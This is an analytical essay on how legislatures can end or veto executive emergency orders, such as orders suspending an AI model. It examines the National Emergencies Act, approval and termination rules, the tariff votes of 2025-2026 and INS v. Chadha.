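# How legislatures can end or veto executive emergency action on AI

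## Emergency powers and the ways a legislature can take them back

An emergency power is legal authority that lets the executive act faster or further than it normally may. Some emergency powers come from a constitution, and others from statutes that a legislature passed in advance. The US Congress has delegated a great many powers this way, as *National Emergency Powers* (Relyea, 2001) notes. Legislatures delegate in advance because a bill has to get through committees and two chambers, and a bank run or a cyberattack can do its damage before the first hearing. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025), a lecture on AI and presidential power, gives the example of Franklin Roosevelt, who used the Trading with the Enemy Act, a statute already in force, to close every American bank in March 1933.

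Emergency powers granted in advance can also remain in force after they are no longer needed. In the early 1970s, the US Senate set up a special committee to study the effects of ending the only national emergency then known to be active, which President Truman had declared in 1950. The committee found that four were in force, including one over a post office strike, according to *National Emergencies Act* (2025), a procedural guide by the Congressional Research Service, the research staff of Congress. Legislatures therefore often keep a reversal right, meaning any legal power to end, or refuse to continue, an executive measure already in force.

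Governments now face the same trade-off in AI emergencies, in which an AI system causes or threatens serious harm and the executive acts before the legislature can deliberate. Officials may order a data centre to shut down or a developer to suspend a model, as happened with two models from the US company Anthropic in June 2026. Legislators can usually respond only afterwards. Can any right to reverse such an order work within days or weeks?

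### Terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from Congress, and *Bills, Resolutions, Nominations, and Treaties* (Hudiburg, 2025) explains the forms that measures take. A joint resolution makes law. Both chambers must pass it in the same words, and it then goes to the President for signature or veto, a constitutional step called presentment. Proposed constitutional amendments skip this step. If the President vetoes a joint resolution, each chamber needs a two-thirds vote to override. A concurrent resolution also passes both chambers, but it does not go to the President or make law.

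For decades Congress wrote statutes that let a concurrent resolution, or a vote of a single chamber or committee, cancel an executive act. The Supreme Court held this device, known as the legislative veto, unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

A privileged resolution is one that members can bring to a floor vote even if chamber leaders oppose it. The privilege matters because most measures never get a vote. Committees can kill a measure by not acting on it, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *“Fast-Track” or Expedited Procedures* (2003), so a statute meant to produce a prompt vote has to set a deadline for the committee, take the measure away from it if the deadline passes, and limit floor debate.

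An approval deadline is the date on which a measure already in force lapses unless the legislature has approved it. Automatic expiry means that a measure ends on a date set in law unless someone renews it, and it matters a great deal who can do so. Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends on its anniversary unless the President publishes a notice continuing it, which only the President can do. Rozenshtein counts more than 40 national emergencies still in effect.

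### The five parts of a reversal right

Any law that gives a legislature the right to reverse emergency action has to settle five things: what starts the time limit, who must be told, who may force a vote, what majority is needed, and what happens if there is no vote. The *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Chip Roy drafted for the U.S. House of Representatives, would settle most of these differently from the National Emergencies Act.

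**When the deadlines start.** Under the 1976 Act, each chamber is supposed to meet within six months of the President's declaration to consider a vote on ending the emergency, though Congress treats the vote as optional. The Act also sets a shorter timetable, measured in days, which starts only when a member's resolution to end the emergency goes to a committee. In practice, no vote takes place unless a member introduces a resolution. Roy's bill limits the emergency to 30 calendar days, starting the day after the President's proclamation. If an armed attack or other emergency has physically prevented Congress from meeting, the 30 days begin when Congress first convenes.

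Both texts require the President to send a declaration to Congress immediately and to publish it. Roy's bill also requires a written report on the circumstances, the expected duration, and the actions and legal authorities the President means to use. Notice may be the weakest point in an AI emergency, because an order sent to one company by private letter, unlike a public proclamation, may leave members unaware that there is anything to reverse.

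Under the 1976 Act, a committee has 15 calendar days to report a resolution to end an emergency. After that, any House member may move to remove the resolution from the committee, while in the Senate it is removed automatically. A floor vote should follow within three days. However, these are internal rules, which each chamber can set aside for itself. In 2019 the House voted not to apply them to one particular emergency for the rest of that Congress.

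A joint resolution can pass with a simple majority, but in practice it often needs more votes. If the president vetoes it, overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. In the Senate, ending debate normally takes 60 of 100 votes, so a minority can block a resolution that has fewer than 60 supporters unless the statute limits debate. Roy's bill limits debate to four hours on whether to take up an approval resolution and ten hours on the resolution itself.

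**What happens if nobody votes.** This part decides more cases than the other four, because not voting is what legislatures mostly do.

### Two defaults

Under a termination rule, an emergency order stays in force until the legislature ends it, while under an approval rule it lapses unless the legislature votes to keep it. The two rules therefore produce opposite results whenever members do nothing, even if they set the same deadline and require the same majority. Aftergood (2019), in *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of “National Emergencies”*, accurately said that an earlier version of the ARTICLE ONE bill would "invert" current law.

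Congress has already tried the softer remedy of requiring itself to review emergencies. The 1976 Act provides that each chamber "shall meet to consider a vote" on every national emergency every six months. Representative Romano Mazzoli told the House in 1975 that members were "consciously and deliberately forcing ourselves to come to grips periodically" with emergencies, but the requirement did not have that effect. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee reviewed President Carter's Iran emergency for two consecutive periods around 1980. After that, the Congressional Research Service found no public record of Congress or its committees discussing the end of an ongoing emergency until a member introduced a termination resolution in the Congress of 2005–2006. The Act attached no consequence to a missed review, and the emergencies continued.

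The tariff fight of 2025 and 2026 comes close to a controlled comparison of the two defaults, because the same President and Congress dealt with much the same policy under each in turn. President Trump imposed tariffs on Canada by declaring an emergency, and in spring 2025 Representative Gregory Meeks introduced a joint resolution to terminate it. House leaders used a rule barring debate to keep the resolution off the floor for months. When that rule expired, the House passed the resolution by 219 to 211, on 11 February 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein in Trump’s Canada Tariffs*, written the next day, predicted a veto and put the chance of an override "between zero and nil". The tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court ended them by ruling on 20 February that the emergency statute did not authorise tariffs.

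The administration then imposed a 10% global tariff under a different law, section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows such a duty for 150 days unless Congress extends it. Congress did not, and the tariff expired at 12:01 a.m. on 24 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *New Section 301 Tariffs Demonstrate Rededication To U.S. Trade Policy* (2026). Congressional inaction, which had protected the earlier tariffs, ended this one without anyone having to defeat a committee chair, win a floor vote or override a veto.

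The lapse did not end the policy. WKYU's *A defiant Trump imposes replacement tariffs on biggest U.S. trading partners* (2026) reported that the administration had timed new tariffs on the country's 60 largest trading partners to take effect the moment the old one ended. It imposed them under section 301 of the same Act, which covers unfair trade practices. The lapse still burdened the administration, because the new tariffs had to rest on an investigation that took months. But an executive with several overlapping powers can often continue a policy after its authority under one of them expires. Roy's bill addresses part of this problem. If Congress failed to approve an emergency, the President could not declare another over the same circumstances for the rest of that term. The President could still use a statute that needs no emergency declaration.

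A lapse is also poor evidence that a legislature opposed an emergency power, or that an approval rule restrained the executive. On 11 August 2025 President Trump took control of the Washington, D.C. police under a 1973 law that limits such control to 30 days unless Congress extends it. Congress held no vote, and the control ended in September. A senior Senate aide said the decision not to vote was "by mutual agreement with the White House", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Congress is not planning a vote to extend Donald Trump’s 30-day takeover* (2025). The mayor had already ordered continuing cooperation with federal forces. National Guard troops and federal officers stayed on the streets, and within about a week of the expiry the President was threatening a new takeover, according to JURIST's *Trump warns of new federal takeover of DC police over ICE cooperation* (2025).

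The same case does show how an approval rule shifts the burden of finding votes to the President. An extension would have needed 60 votes in the Senate, according to Bloomberg Government's *GOP Lets Trump’s DC Takeover End as They Target New Crime Bills* (2025), and Democrats were firmly against one. The President would have needed Democratic votes to get more time, whereas under a termination rule his opponents would have needed Republican votes to end the takeover.

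### A 30-day suspension under three rules

To see the difference, suppose a legislature has two chambers of 100 members each. The government orders a company to suspend an AI model for 30 days and can renew the order indefinitely unless the law prevents it. In each chamber, 55 members oppose the suspension and 45 support it, and all vote accordingly. The head of government will veto any measure that would end the order.

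| Rule | What opponents need | If the chambers vote | If nobody votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Termination, subject to veto | 67 votes in both chambers | Order stays in force | Order stays in force |
| Termination, no veto | 51 votes in both chambers | Order ends once the second chamber has voted | Order stays in force |
| Approval by day 30, or lapse | 50 votes in either chamber | Order lapses on day 30 | Order lapses on day 30 |

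If the executive can veto, the opponents fall 12 votes short in each chamber, and 34 supporters in a single chamber can keep the suspension going even if the other 166 legislators oppose it. Without the veto, 55 votes are enough, provided the vote takes place. This was the American rule until *Chadha*, when Congress could end a national emergency by concurrent resolution. In 1985 Congress amended the 1976 Act to require a joint resolution instead.

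Under the approval rule, opponents do not have to act. Supporters must win a majority in both chambers, and they have only 45 votes in each. The head of government's veto no longer matters either, because an executive that wants to keep its order will sign the resolution approving it.

The approval rule works less well when the numbers are reversed. Suppose 55 members support the suspension because the model is dangerous. Both termination rules leave the order standing, as the majority wishes. The approval rule does so only if supporters can get their vote in time. If one chamber needs 60 votes to end debate, the order lapses and the model goes back into service against the will of most legislators. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on whether a needless suspension that the legislature cannot end does more harm than a necessary one that lapses.

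Timing further complicates the comparison. The 1976 Act allows each chamber up to 15 days in committee and three on the floor. If both chambers use all of that time, the second vote comes on day 36, so even a majority that faces no veto would win six days after the first suspension had expired. A majority could finish much sooner, but the Act doesn't require it to. The approval rule guarantees an end on day 30 but no earlier, so the company would lose a month even if all 55 opponents thought the order baseless on day 1.

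The obvious fix is a shorter deadline. A seven-day deadline would limit the loss to a week, but it would also give members only a week to understand a technical dispute in which the executive holds most of the evidence. Existing proposals move more slowly. Roy's bill lets the second chamber skip the committee stage when it receives an approval resolution from the first, but the first chamber's committee can still hold the resolution for ten days. The ACLU, which supports the ARTICLE ONE approach, regards 30 days as enough time to manage the immediate aftermath of a serious crisis. Rozenshtein suggests limiting emergency declarations to 30 or 60 days without renewal, while conceding that any President can veto such a limit. Yet in his hypothetical AI-enabled attack on the power grid, the crisis may pass in 48 hours while the emergency surveillance continues. A 30-day limit would let that surveillance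 run for four weeks after the danger had passed.

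## Ending a US national emergency by joint resolution

Congress has used the National Emergencies Act to end an emergency only once in fifty years. Under section 202 (official text in govinfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense*), an emergency ends when the President proclaims it over, when the President lets it lapse on its anniversary, or when Congress enacts a joint resolution terminating it. Until 1985 a concurrent resolution was enough. The powers that depend on the declaration then stop. For example, President Trump's 2025 tariffs on Canada rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which the President can use only after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad. Ending the emergency would therefore have ended the tariffs, as Inside Trade explained at the time.

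### From introduction to the President's desk

A termination resolution takes almost no time to draft because members have nearly always used the same one-sentence text, which names the declaration and terminates it. A member of either chamber can introduce one on any day.

The standard sentence ends the whole emergency, however, and cannot end just one measure taken under it. Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used this limit in the February 2026 debate on the Canada tariffs (Congressional Record, 2026). He insisted that the resolution was "not a debate about tariffs" because it would end an emergency over fentanyl, and he repeatedly asked its sponsor, Gregory Meeks, whether 5,000 deaths a year in New York were an emergency. A legislator who thought an AI system was dangerous but objected to a particular shutdown order could face the same attack.

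A committee has 15 days to report a resolution, counting from the day after referral. If it misses the deadline, a House member can move to take the resolution away from the committee. That motion gets 20 minutes of debate and needs a majority to pass. Opponents can move to table it, which ends the attempt if a majority agrees.

In the Senate, a resolution can be removed from committee automatically, but the Congressional Research Service found only two occasions before February 2025 when this had happened. Senators usually agree unanimously on a date and a time limit for considering the resolution instead. The automatic rule still gives each senator some leverage, because any senator who refuses to agree can insist on the statutory timetable and disrupt the Senate's other business.

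The drafters took the three-day limit for a floor vote from the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a law on military action abroad. The Senate has read the limit in that law as 72 hours, counted whether or not it is in session. A simple majority can then pass the resolution, because opponents cannot prolong debate past the deadline.

Members can still try to amend the resolution. In 2019 the House added language about antisemitism to a war powers resolution on Yemen. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, reportedly judged the addition off topic. The resolution lost its right to a quick vote, and the Senate had to pass a separate version. An amendment that few members dare oppose can therefore obstruct a resolution as much as a hostile committee can.

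If both chambers use all their time and pass the same text, they finish on day 36 (15 + 3 + 15 + 3). If their texts differ, they can appoint a conference committee drawn from both chambers. The committee has six days to report, and the chambers have another six to vote, which brings the total to 48 days. That total excludes the time it takes to set up the conference. The Act calls for this to be done "promptly", but it can require 60 votes in the Senate. If the chambers pass amendments back and forth instead, no deadline applies, and either chamber can stall the resolution by ignoring it.

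The Constitution then gives the President ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the resolution. Even if Congress meets every deadline and agrees on the text at the first attempt, the process could take about seven weeks from start to signature.

The Act's deadlines no longer apply after a veto. The chamber that first passed the resolution votes first on an override, and Senate debate is unlimited unless senators agree to a limit. Supporters who have the two-thirds needed for an override also have the 60 votes needed to end debate, so the lack of a limit mainly delays them.

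### How long it has taken

Three termination resolutions passed both chambers between 1976 and 2023. The fastest took 17 days from introduction to House passage. It targeted the emergency that President Trump had declared in February 2019 to fund a wall on the southern border. A senator introduced it on 10 September 2019, the Senate passed it on 25 September after 15 days in the Senate Armed Services Committee, and the House passed it two days later.

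An earlier resolution against the same emergency cleared both chambers 20 days after its introduction and 27 days after the President's declaration. The House passed it in four days, without waiting for its committee, and the Senate again waited out the 15 days. A contested resolution probably can't pass much faster than these two did, because House leaders wanted both votes. If a Senate committee won't report a resolution, the minimum wait is 15 days unless every senator agrees to go faster.

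The third resolution, on the COVID-19 emergency, took 79 days to pass both chambers and 91 to become law. Part of the delay came from Senate practice. The Congressional Research Service infers that the Senate allows only one fast-track resolution on a given emergency in each six-month review period, counted from the declaration. The Senate had already voted on the COVID-19 emergency in November 2022, so when the House sent over a new resolution on 2 February 2023, the Senate's 15 days did not begin until the next period opened on 13 March.

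In a short emergency, this could matter more than the 36 days. If the Senate rejected a resolution in the third week of an AI emergency, and evidence in the sixth week showed the order was a mistake, supporters would have no guaranteed second vote until the seventh month. They would therefore have to choose whether to seek a vote early, with little information, or wait.

Recesses also delay votes. The November 2022 resolution came out of committee automatically on 11 October, while the Senate was holding only brief formal sessions. Senators returned on 14 November and passed it the next day, 54 days after its introduction.

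### The votes

The table lists the main votes to end an emergency since 2019. The fourth column gives two-thirds of the votes cast, the number an override would have needed with the same turnout. Two of the rows are override attempts.

| Emergency | Chamber and date | Vote | Two-thirds | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Border wall | House, 26 Feb 2019 | 245–182 | 285 | 40 short |
| Border wall | Senate, 14 Mar 2019 | 59–41 | 67 | 8 short |
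| Border wall (override) | House, 26 Mar 2019 | 248–181 | 286 | 38 short |
| Border wall | Senate, 25 Sep 2019 | 54–41 | 64 | 10 short |
| Border wall | House, 27 Sep 2019 | 236–174 | 274 | 38 short |
| Border wall (override) | Senate, 17 Oct 2019 | 53–36 | 60 | 7 short |
| COVID-19 | Senate, 3 Mar 2022 | 48–47 | 64 | 16 short |
| COVID-19 | Senate, 15 Nov 2022 | 62–36 | 66 | 4 short |
| COVID-19 | House, 1 Feb 2023 | 229–197 | 284 | 55 short |
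| COVID-19 | Senate, 29 Mar 2023 | 68–23 | 61 | 7 over |
| Canada tariffs | Senate, Apr 2025 | 51–48 | 66 | 15 short |
| Brazil tariffs | Senate, 28 Oct 2025 | 52–48 | 67 | 15 short |
| Canada tariffs | Senate, 29 Oct 2025 | 50–46 | 64 | 14 short |
| Canada tariffs | House, 11 Feb 2026 | 219–211 | 287 | 68 short |

Trump vetoed the first border resolution the day after it passed and the second on 15 October 2019. Each override attempt failed in the first chamber to vote on it, so the other chamber never voted.

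The COVID resolution became law because President Biden signed it, on 10 April 2023, when the emergency was more than three years old. The Senate had passed it with more than the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto, but the House was 55 votes short of two-thirds, so a veto would probably have kept the emergency in force. The one success therefore shows that Congress can end an emergency that the President is willing to end, which he could do himself by proclamation.

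A resolution to end an emergency can reach a vote with little support. In July 2023 the House voted on five resolutions to end old emergencies that were the basis for sanctions and other measures concerning Congo, Libya, Iraq, Yemen and Syria, and none got more than 30 votes.

The tariff votes were closer and more partisan. Senator Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, forced the October 2025 vote on Canada without the cooperation of Senate leaders, CBS News reported. It was one of three votes on tariff emergencies in three days. The Washington Times (2025) reported the result on Brazil, and Castanet's *Senate vote on nullifying tariffs on Canada demonstrates opposition* reported the result on Canada. Forcing a vote does not guarantee a majority. A measure against Trump's global tariffs had failed in April on a 49–49 tie, according to Michigan Public (2025).

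### How the House stopped the calendar

All of the Senate's tariff resolutions also needed approval from the House, where leaders had suspended the procedure. Section 202 allows this because it recognises each chamber's right to change the deadlines "at any time". Congress could not easily have written a stronger guarantee of a vote, because the Constitution lets each chamber set its own rules.

Both parties have used the House's power to suspend the deadlines for acting on a resolution to end an emergency. In 2019, the Democratic majority suspended them for the border-wall emergency in the same rule that brought the first resolution against it to a vote. In June 2021, a Democratic House suspended them for a resolution on COVID-19 introduced by Representative Paul Gosar, an Arizona Republican. That rule identified his resolution by number, so two days later he introduced another with identical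 wording. The House then adopted a second rule, which covered every resolution on the COVID-19 emergency and stayed in force for the rest of that Congress. The Senate passed two COVID-19 resolutions in 2022, one of them with 62 votes, but they did not advance in the House.

In March 2025 the House's Republican majority adopted a rule that stopped days from counting as calendar days under the National Emergencies Act. Meeks had introduced his resolution on the Canada tariffs on 6 March. Because of the rule, the committee's 15 days never ran out, and he could not move to take the resolution out of committee. The House voted 342 days after he introduced it, although the Act allows the first chamber only 18.

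The block failed because it needed renewing. It expired on Tuesday, 10 February 2026, and Speaker Mike Johnson proposed a new rule to extend it until August, arguing that the House should wait for the Supreme Court's decision on the tariffs. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, three Republicans, Thomas Massie, Don Bacon and Kevin Kiley, joined every Democrat in opposing the rule. Republicans held the House by only 218 to 214, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US House backs bid to end Canadian tariffs in rare rebuke* (2026), so three defections would defeat the rule 215 to 217 if everyone voted. The Associated Press' *House Votes to Slap Back Trump’s Tariffs on Canada* (2026) described Johnson talking to holdouts on the floor late that evening while the vote stayed open.

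The leaders had in effect put themselves under an approval rule. Supporters of the resolution needed a majority to undo the block while it lasted, but once it expired, Johnson needed a majority to continue it and couldn't get one. If the original rule had covered the whole two-year Congress, as the 2019 one did, those three defections might have changed nothing.

The next day the House debated the resolution for an hour. Meeks told members that "a day is a day" and that they would finally vote. Three more Republicans, Dan Newhouse, Brian Fitzpatrick and Jeff Hurd, joined the first three in support. One Democrat, Jared Golden, voted against it.

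### Sixty-eight votes short

The vote was 219 to 211. Overriding a veto would have taken two-thirds of the 430 votes cast, or 287, so the resolution was 68 votes short. Since 210 of the 211 opponents were Republicans, nearly a third of those Republicans would have had to change sides. Kevin Hassett, the President's chief economic adviser, told reporters that Trump would make sure Congress did not repeal his tariffs.

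Even a two-thirds vote on passage would not have guaranteed an override. The Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that in January 2026 the House failed to override vetoes of two domestic bills that had passed by veto-proof margins. Many Republicans changed their votes to side with the President. The totals changed much less in the 2019 border votes. The first override attempt got three more votes than the resolution had on passage, and the second got one fewer.

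Trump never had to veto the Canada resolution. The Senate received it on 12 February and sent it to the Finance Committee. Eight days later, the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs. PolicySoup's legislative tracker, *Relating to a national emergency by the President on February 1, 2025*, lists the referral to committee as the resolution's latest step. On 17 February, three days before the ruling overtook it, Meeks had also introduced a resolution against the global tariffs, U.S. Congress' *Terminating the national emergency declared to impose global tariffs* (2026).

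By that point both chambers had voted to end the Canada emergency, the Senate twice, but they had not passed the same measure. The Senate's October resolution, U.S. Congress' *Terminating the national emergency declared to impose duties* (2025), reached the House on 31 October and was "held at the desk", according to The Lobby News' *A joint resolution terminating the national emergency declared to impose duties*. In February the House passed its own resolution instead. If it had passed the Senate's, as it did with the second border-wall resolution in 2019, the measure would have gone to the President. Some fast-track statutes require a chamber to vote on the other's version when both have one in progress. The National Emergencies Act does not, so both chambers can vote to end an emergency without sending the President a measure to sign or veto.

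The tariffs on Canada came back in August 2026. The new rate was 50% on goods ranging from hockey sticks to cement and honey, according to *Schumer to introduce bill targeting Trump’s latest tariffs on Canada* (Malone, 2026). This time the President relied on section 338 of the Tariff Act of 1930. Senators could not force a vote on tariffs under that law, according to *Why the Senate won’t vote to repeal new Canada tariffs* (Everett, 2026). Opponents had to use ordinary bills, which the Senate does not have to vote on. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York said Republicans blocked hers on 29 September, the day an import ban on some Canadian alcohol and dairy products took effect, according to *Gillibrand says Senate Republicans blocked her bill* (WNYMedia, 2026).

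Representative Adrian Smith, a Nebraska Republican who said he was no fan of tariffs, had predicted something like this in the February debate. He argued that ending the emergency would not change the President's tariff strategy, "just the conditions", because Congress had given him other tariff powers. He was right about the strategy, but the change in conditions favoured the President. Section 202 applies only to emergencies the President has declared under the Act. When the President moves the same policy to a different statute, members lose the right to force a vote and any hope of winning one.

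### What a losing vote can achieve

Most observers called the tariff votes symbolic. The Council on Foreign Relations treated the House vote as an example of why Congress struggles to constrain presidents. Members can foresee the veto, and few want to risk their careers on a vote that will change nothing. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, told Republicans in April 2025 that the Canada resolution was a political gambit to embarrass Trump, according to *4 GOP senators vote with Democrats to undo Trump tariffs on Canada*, from Senator Klobuchar's office.

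House leaders spent most of a year preventing a vote, which would be hard to explain if these votes had no political consequences. Within minutes of the February vote, Trump threatened that any Republican who voted against tariffs would "seriously suffer the consequences come Election time". Meeks said most Republicans knew the tariffs were unpopular and did not want to be on record. That explanation seems right but incomplete. A forced vote makes members of the President's party choose between angering him and angering their constituents. The political risk falls mainly on those members, and the President is affected only if enough of them start to push back.

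Kaine predicted in October 2025 that higher prices would make it "untenable" for Republicans to keep supporting whatever Trump wanted. The Senate's Canada votes offer a partial test, since senators voted on the same emergency twice, about seven months apart. The same four Republicans voted yes both times, and the total in favor fell from 51 to 50. Between the votes, in August 2025, Trump raised the tariff on many Canadian goods from 25% to 35%, and by early 2026 he was threatening 100%. Six House Republicans broke with him that February, but 210 did not.

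The best candidate for a case in which a president gave way to a termination resolution dates from 2005. On 20 October, Representative George Miller introduced the first such resolution under the Act, against an emergency that President George W. Bush had declared over Hurricane Katrina. Bush revoked the proclamation on 3 November, one day before the committee's 15 days to report the resolution ran out. Miller still moved to take the resolution from the committee on 7 November, but let the House set his motion aside without a vote. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that Bush wanted to avoid a forced vote, which could have publicly divided the Republicans who controlled the House. He may have had other reasons to revoke the proclamation. If the threat of a vote did persuade him, it took 14 days, less time than any termination resolution has taken to pass both chambers.

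A war powers dispute in June 2026 produced a smaller concession, a private briefing for one senator. On 23 June the Senate passed a resolution to block Trump's war in Iran, with four Republicans in favour. The next day Trump berated Republican senators in person and harshly criticised one of the four, Bill Cassidy of Louisiana. Hours later Vice President JD Vance and the envoy Steve Witkoff gave Cassidy a private White House briefing on the war. He then returned to the Capitol and voted against a nearly identical resolution, which failed (Jalonick, Sloan and colleagues, 2026, *Senate Republicans reject war powers resolution after Trump berates them*).

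Cassidy had lost his re-election bid the month before, after Trump endorsed his opponent, so the threats against other Republicans were credible. His vote still got him information that the White House had not given him before. The White House got a vote in return, and the Senate reversed itself within about a day. In an AI emergency, where the executive may hold most of the technical evidence, such a briefing could greatly help a legislator judge whether an order was justified.

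Repeated votes did once lead to a law, which ended the COVID emergency. Senate support grew from 48 votes in March 2022 to 62 in November and 68 the following March, when enough Democrats had joined that the President faced a bipartisan majority. The votes may have helped build that majority, but the pandemic was also receding, and control of the House had switched parties in between. The process took 13 months. A 30-day suspension of an AI model would end before the Senate's fast-track procedure allowed a second vote.

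## The legislative veto and INS v. Chadha

The President's vetoes defeated both border-wall resolutions, and Congress held the tariff votes knowing that another veto was possible. For half a century, the legislative veto let Congress block executive actions without facing a presidential veto. Louis Fisher's *The Legislative Veto* describes the device as a bargain in which officials got broad powers on condition that Congress could control their decisions without passing another law.

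### A cheap way to cancel

The number of votes needed to cancel an executive act depended on which part of Congress the statute named. Under a one-chamber veto, either the House or the Senate could cancel the act by majority vote. A two-chamber veto required a concurrent resolution, and a committee veto required a majority of one committee. If every member votes, 51 senators can carry a one-chamber veto and 16 members can carry a committee of 30, whereas overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives.

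The legislative veto began with Herbert Hoover, who wanted authority to reorganise the federal government and in 1929 offered to let Congress keep a power to revise what he did. Congress agreed in 1932, in a law that let either chamber reject a reorganisation plan. Within a year Hoover was citing his Attorney General's doubts about its constitutionality, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026). Franklin Roosevelt signed the Lend-Lease Act of 1941, which let Congress end his authority under it by concurrent resolution, although he privately believed that this clause was invalid.

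Congress used its veto to reject 23 of the 115 reorganisation plans that Presidents had submitted, according to Justice Byron White's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *INS v. Chadha* (1983). By 1975 Congress had written 295 veto provisions, more than half of them since 1970, into 196 statutes. The 1970s laws on war powers, national emergencies, arms sales and nuclear exports all relied on legislative vetoes.

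INS v. Chadha arose under deportation law, where Congress had changed its own role in deciding who could stay several times. Before 1940, a deportable person could stay only if Congress passed a private bill, a law for that one individual. Representative Martin Dies complained in 1937 that the House had just spent more than five hours on four such bills without disposing of any. In 1940 Congress let the Attorney General suspend deportations unless both chambers objected. In 1948 it began requiring both chambers to approve each suspension. A year later the House Judiciary Committee reported that voting on thousands of cases a year was "not workable". The 1952 Act therefore let each suspension stand unless one chamber objected.

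That history is a reason not to require congressional approval when there are many decisions to approve. The reason is weaker for AI shutdown orders, which would presumably be rare enough for Congress to vote on each one.

### The House and Jagdish Chadha

Jagdish Rai Chadha, who was born in Kenya and held a British passport, came to the United States as a student in 1966 and stayed after his visa expired in 1972. He admitted he was deportable and asked the Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS) to suspend his deportation. The law allowed this for people of good character who had lived in the country for seven years and would suffer extreme hardship if deported. In June 1974 an immigration judge found that he qualified. The government reported the suspension to Congress, and either chamber had until the end of its next session to object.

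For a year and a half, neither house did. On 12 December 1975, a week before the deadline, Representative Joshua Eilberg introduced a resolution against Chadha and five others among the 340 people whose cases his committee had reviewed. The House passed it four days later without a debate, a recorded vote or a printed copy for members to read. Eilberg told them the committee felt that the six did not meet the statutory requirements, particularly on hardship. A year earlier, he had assured a colleague that a similar resolution merely confirmed what the Attorney General intended, when it actually overruled him.

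The INS considered the House's veto unconstitutional but obeyed it, and an immigration judge ordered Chadha deported in November 1976. When he appealed to the federal courts, the INS took his side, so the House and Senate joined the case to defend the statute. The Supreme Court ruled for Chadha by seven votes to two on 23 June 1983, seven and a half years after the House vote.

### The majority's argument

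Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for six justices, started from the text of the Constitution. Article I gives all federal legislative power to a Congress of two chambers and requires every bill to go to the President. James Madison worried at the Constitutional Convention that Congress could evade this presentment requirement by calling a bill a "resolution" or a "vote", so the Convention extended it to every order, resolution or vote that needs the approval of both chambers.

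Burger distinguished legislative acts from the other things a chamber does, such as setting its own rules, by their purpose and effect. A vote is legislative if it alters "the legal rights, duties, and relations of persons" outside Congress. The House vote did so because it required the Attorney General to deport Chadha, who would otherwise have stayed in the country. Burger also pointed out that without the veto clause, Congress could have forced the deportation only by passing a law.

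The House's action therefore needed a majority in both chambers and presentment to the President, and it had neither. Burger supported this conclusion with the four powers that the Constitution expressly lets one chamber use alone. The House can impeach, and the Senate can try impeachments, confirm appointments and approve treaties. Since the framers spelled out these exceptions, he would not infer a fifth.

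The majority's argument depends mostly on its definition of a legislative act, which is the easiest part to attack. The Attorney General's suspension of Chadha's deportation had also altered his legal rights, yet nobody thought it needed a vote in Congress. Burger replied that an official applying a statute cannot go beyond its limits and that courts can enforce those limits. White answered that the same statute limited the veto. He added that courts had never reviewed a decision to suspend a deportation, since the person who wins has no reason to appeal. The majority conceded this in a footnote.

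White has the stronger argument in that exchange, but Burger could have distinguished more firmly between the Attorney General's power and the House's. The Attorney General had to apply the statutory tests of residence, character and hardship, whereas the House could object for any reason or none. The House's power therefore looks much more like making law than applying it.

Burger accepted that the veto was a "convenient shortcut" but thought this irrelevant. He wrote that neither the Constitution nor the Court's precedents allowed Congress or the President to avoid constitutional procedures because they were slow. His opinion made no exception for emergencies. Two weeks later the Court upheld a decision striking down a two-chamber veto over Federal Trade Commission rules, so a veto that bypasses the President is unconstitutional even if both chambers approve it.

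### Powell, White and Rehnquist

Justice Lewis Powell agreed that Chadha should win but thought the majority had ruled far too broadly. In his view, the House had acted as a court when it decided that six named people failed a legal test, without giving them a hearing or a lawyer, instead of making a general rule. He compared this to one chamber finding a person guilty after a jury had acquitted him. Powell thought this was enough to settle the case and would have left the validity of other vetoes, including the one in the War Powers Resolution, undecided.

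Powell's narrower ground would matter in an AI emergency because a shutdown order usually names one company. A committee that overruled officials to impose a shutdown would be doing to that company what the House did to Chadha. Lifting a shutdown, however, takes away nobody's liberty, and Powell saw less danger of oppression when Congress grants individuals a benefit. His reasoning might therefore have allowed a veto that only released companies from orders, though the majority's reasoning forbids it.

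White's dissent focused on the balance of power. He argued that without the veto, Congress would have to either stop delegating and try to write laws detailed enough for every circumstance, or delegate and lose control to people who were not elected to make policy. The Court had allowed Congress to give agencies sweeping authority under standards as vague as "public interest", and White saw no reason why the Constitution should forbid Congress to attach a check to that authority. The Court had also upheld a law that let farmers veto orders of the Secretary of Agriculture, so Congress could apparently give private citizens a kind of veto that it could not keep for itself.

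The argument still has supporters. Postell (2026), a politics professor at Hillsdale College, links *Chadha* to the nondelegation doctrine, which limits how much lawmaking power Congress may give away. He argues that if the Court will not enforce that limit, it should overrule *Chadha* and let Congress overturn agency decisions without involving the President.

Defenders of the ruling predicted instead that Congress would delegate more carefully once it lost the legislative veto. The National Emergencies Act gives that prediction little support. When Congress rewrote the act's termination clause in 1985, it left the emergency powers unchanged and accepted a weaker check on them.

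Justice William Rehnquist dissented on severability, which is whether the rest of a statute survives when a court strikes down one part. For forty years Congress had refused to let the executive suspend deportations without some congressional control, so Rehnquist concluded that if the veto fell, the power to suspend had to fall too, and Chadha would be deported anyway. The majority relied on a clause in the immigration law under which the remainder would stand if "any particular provision" proved invalid. It also thought Congress would not have wanted to go back to private bills.

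Rehnquist's account of what Congress wanted is more convincing, but his approach lost. In *Alaska Airlines v. Brock* (1987) the Court again removed a veto and kept the rest of the statute, and lower courts have mostly done the same. So the executive usually keeps all the power Congress gave it, without the control Congress got in exchange. One exception is a 1987 federal appeals court ruling that the President's power to defer spending could not survive without its one-chamber veto.

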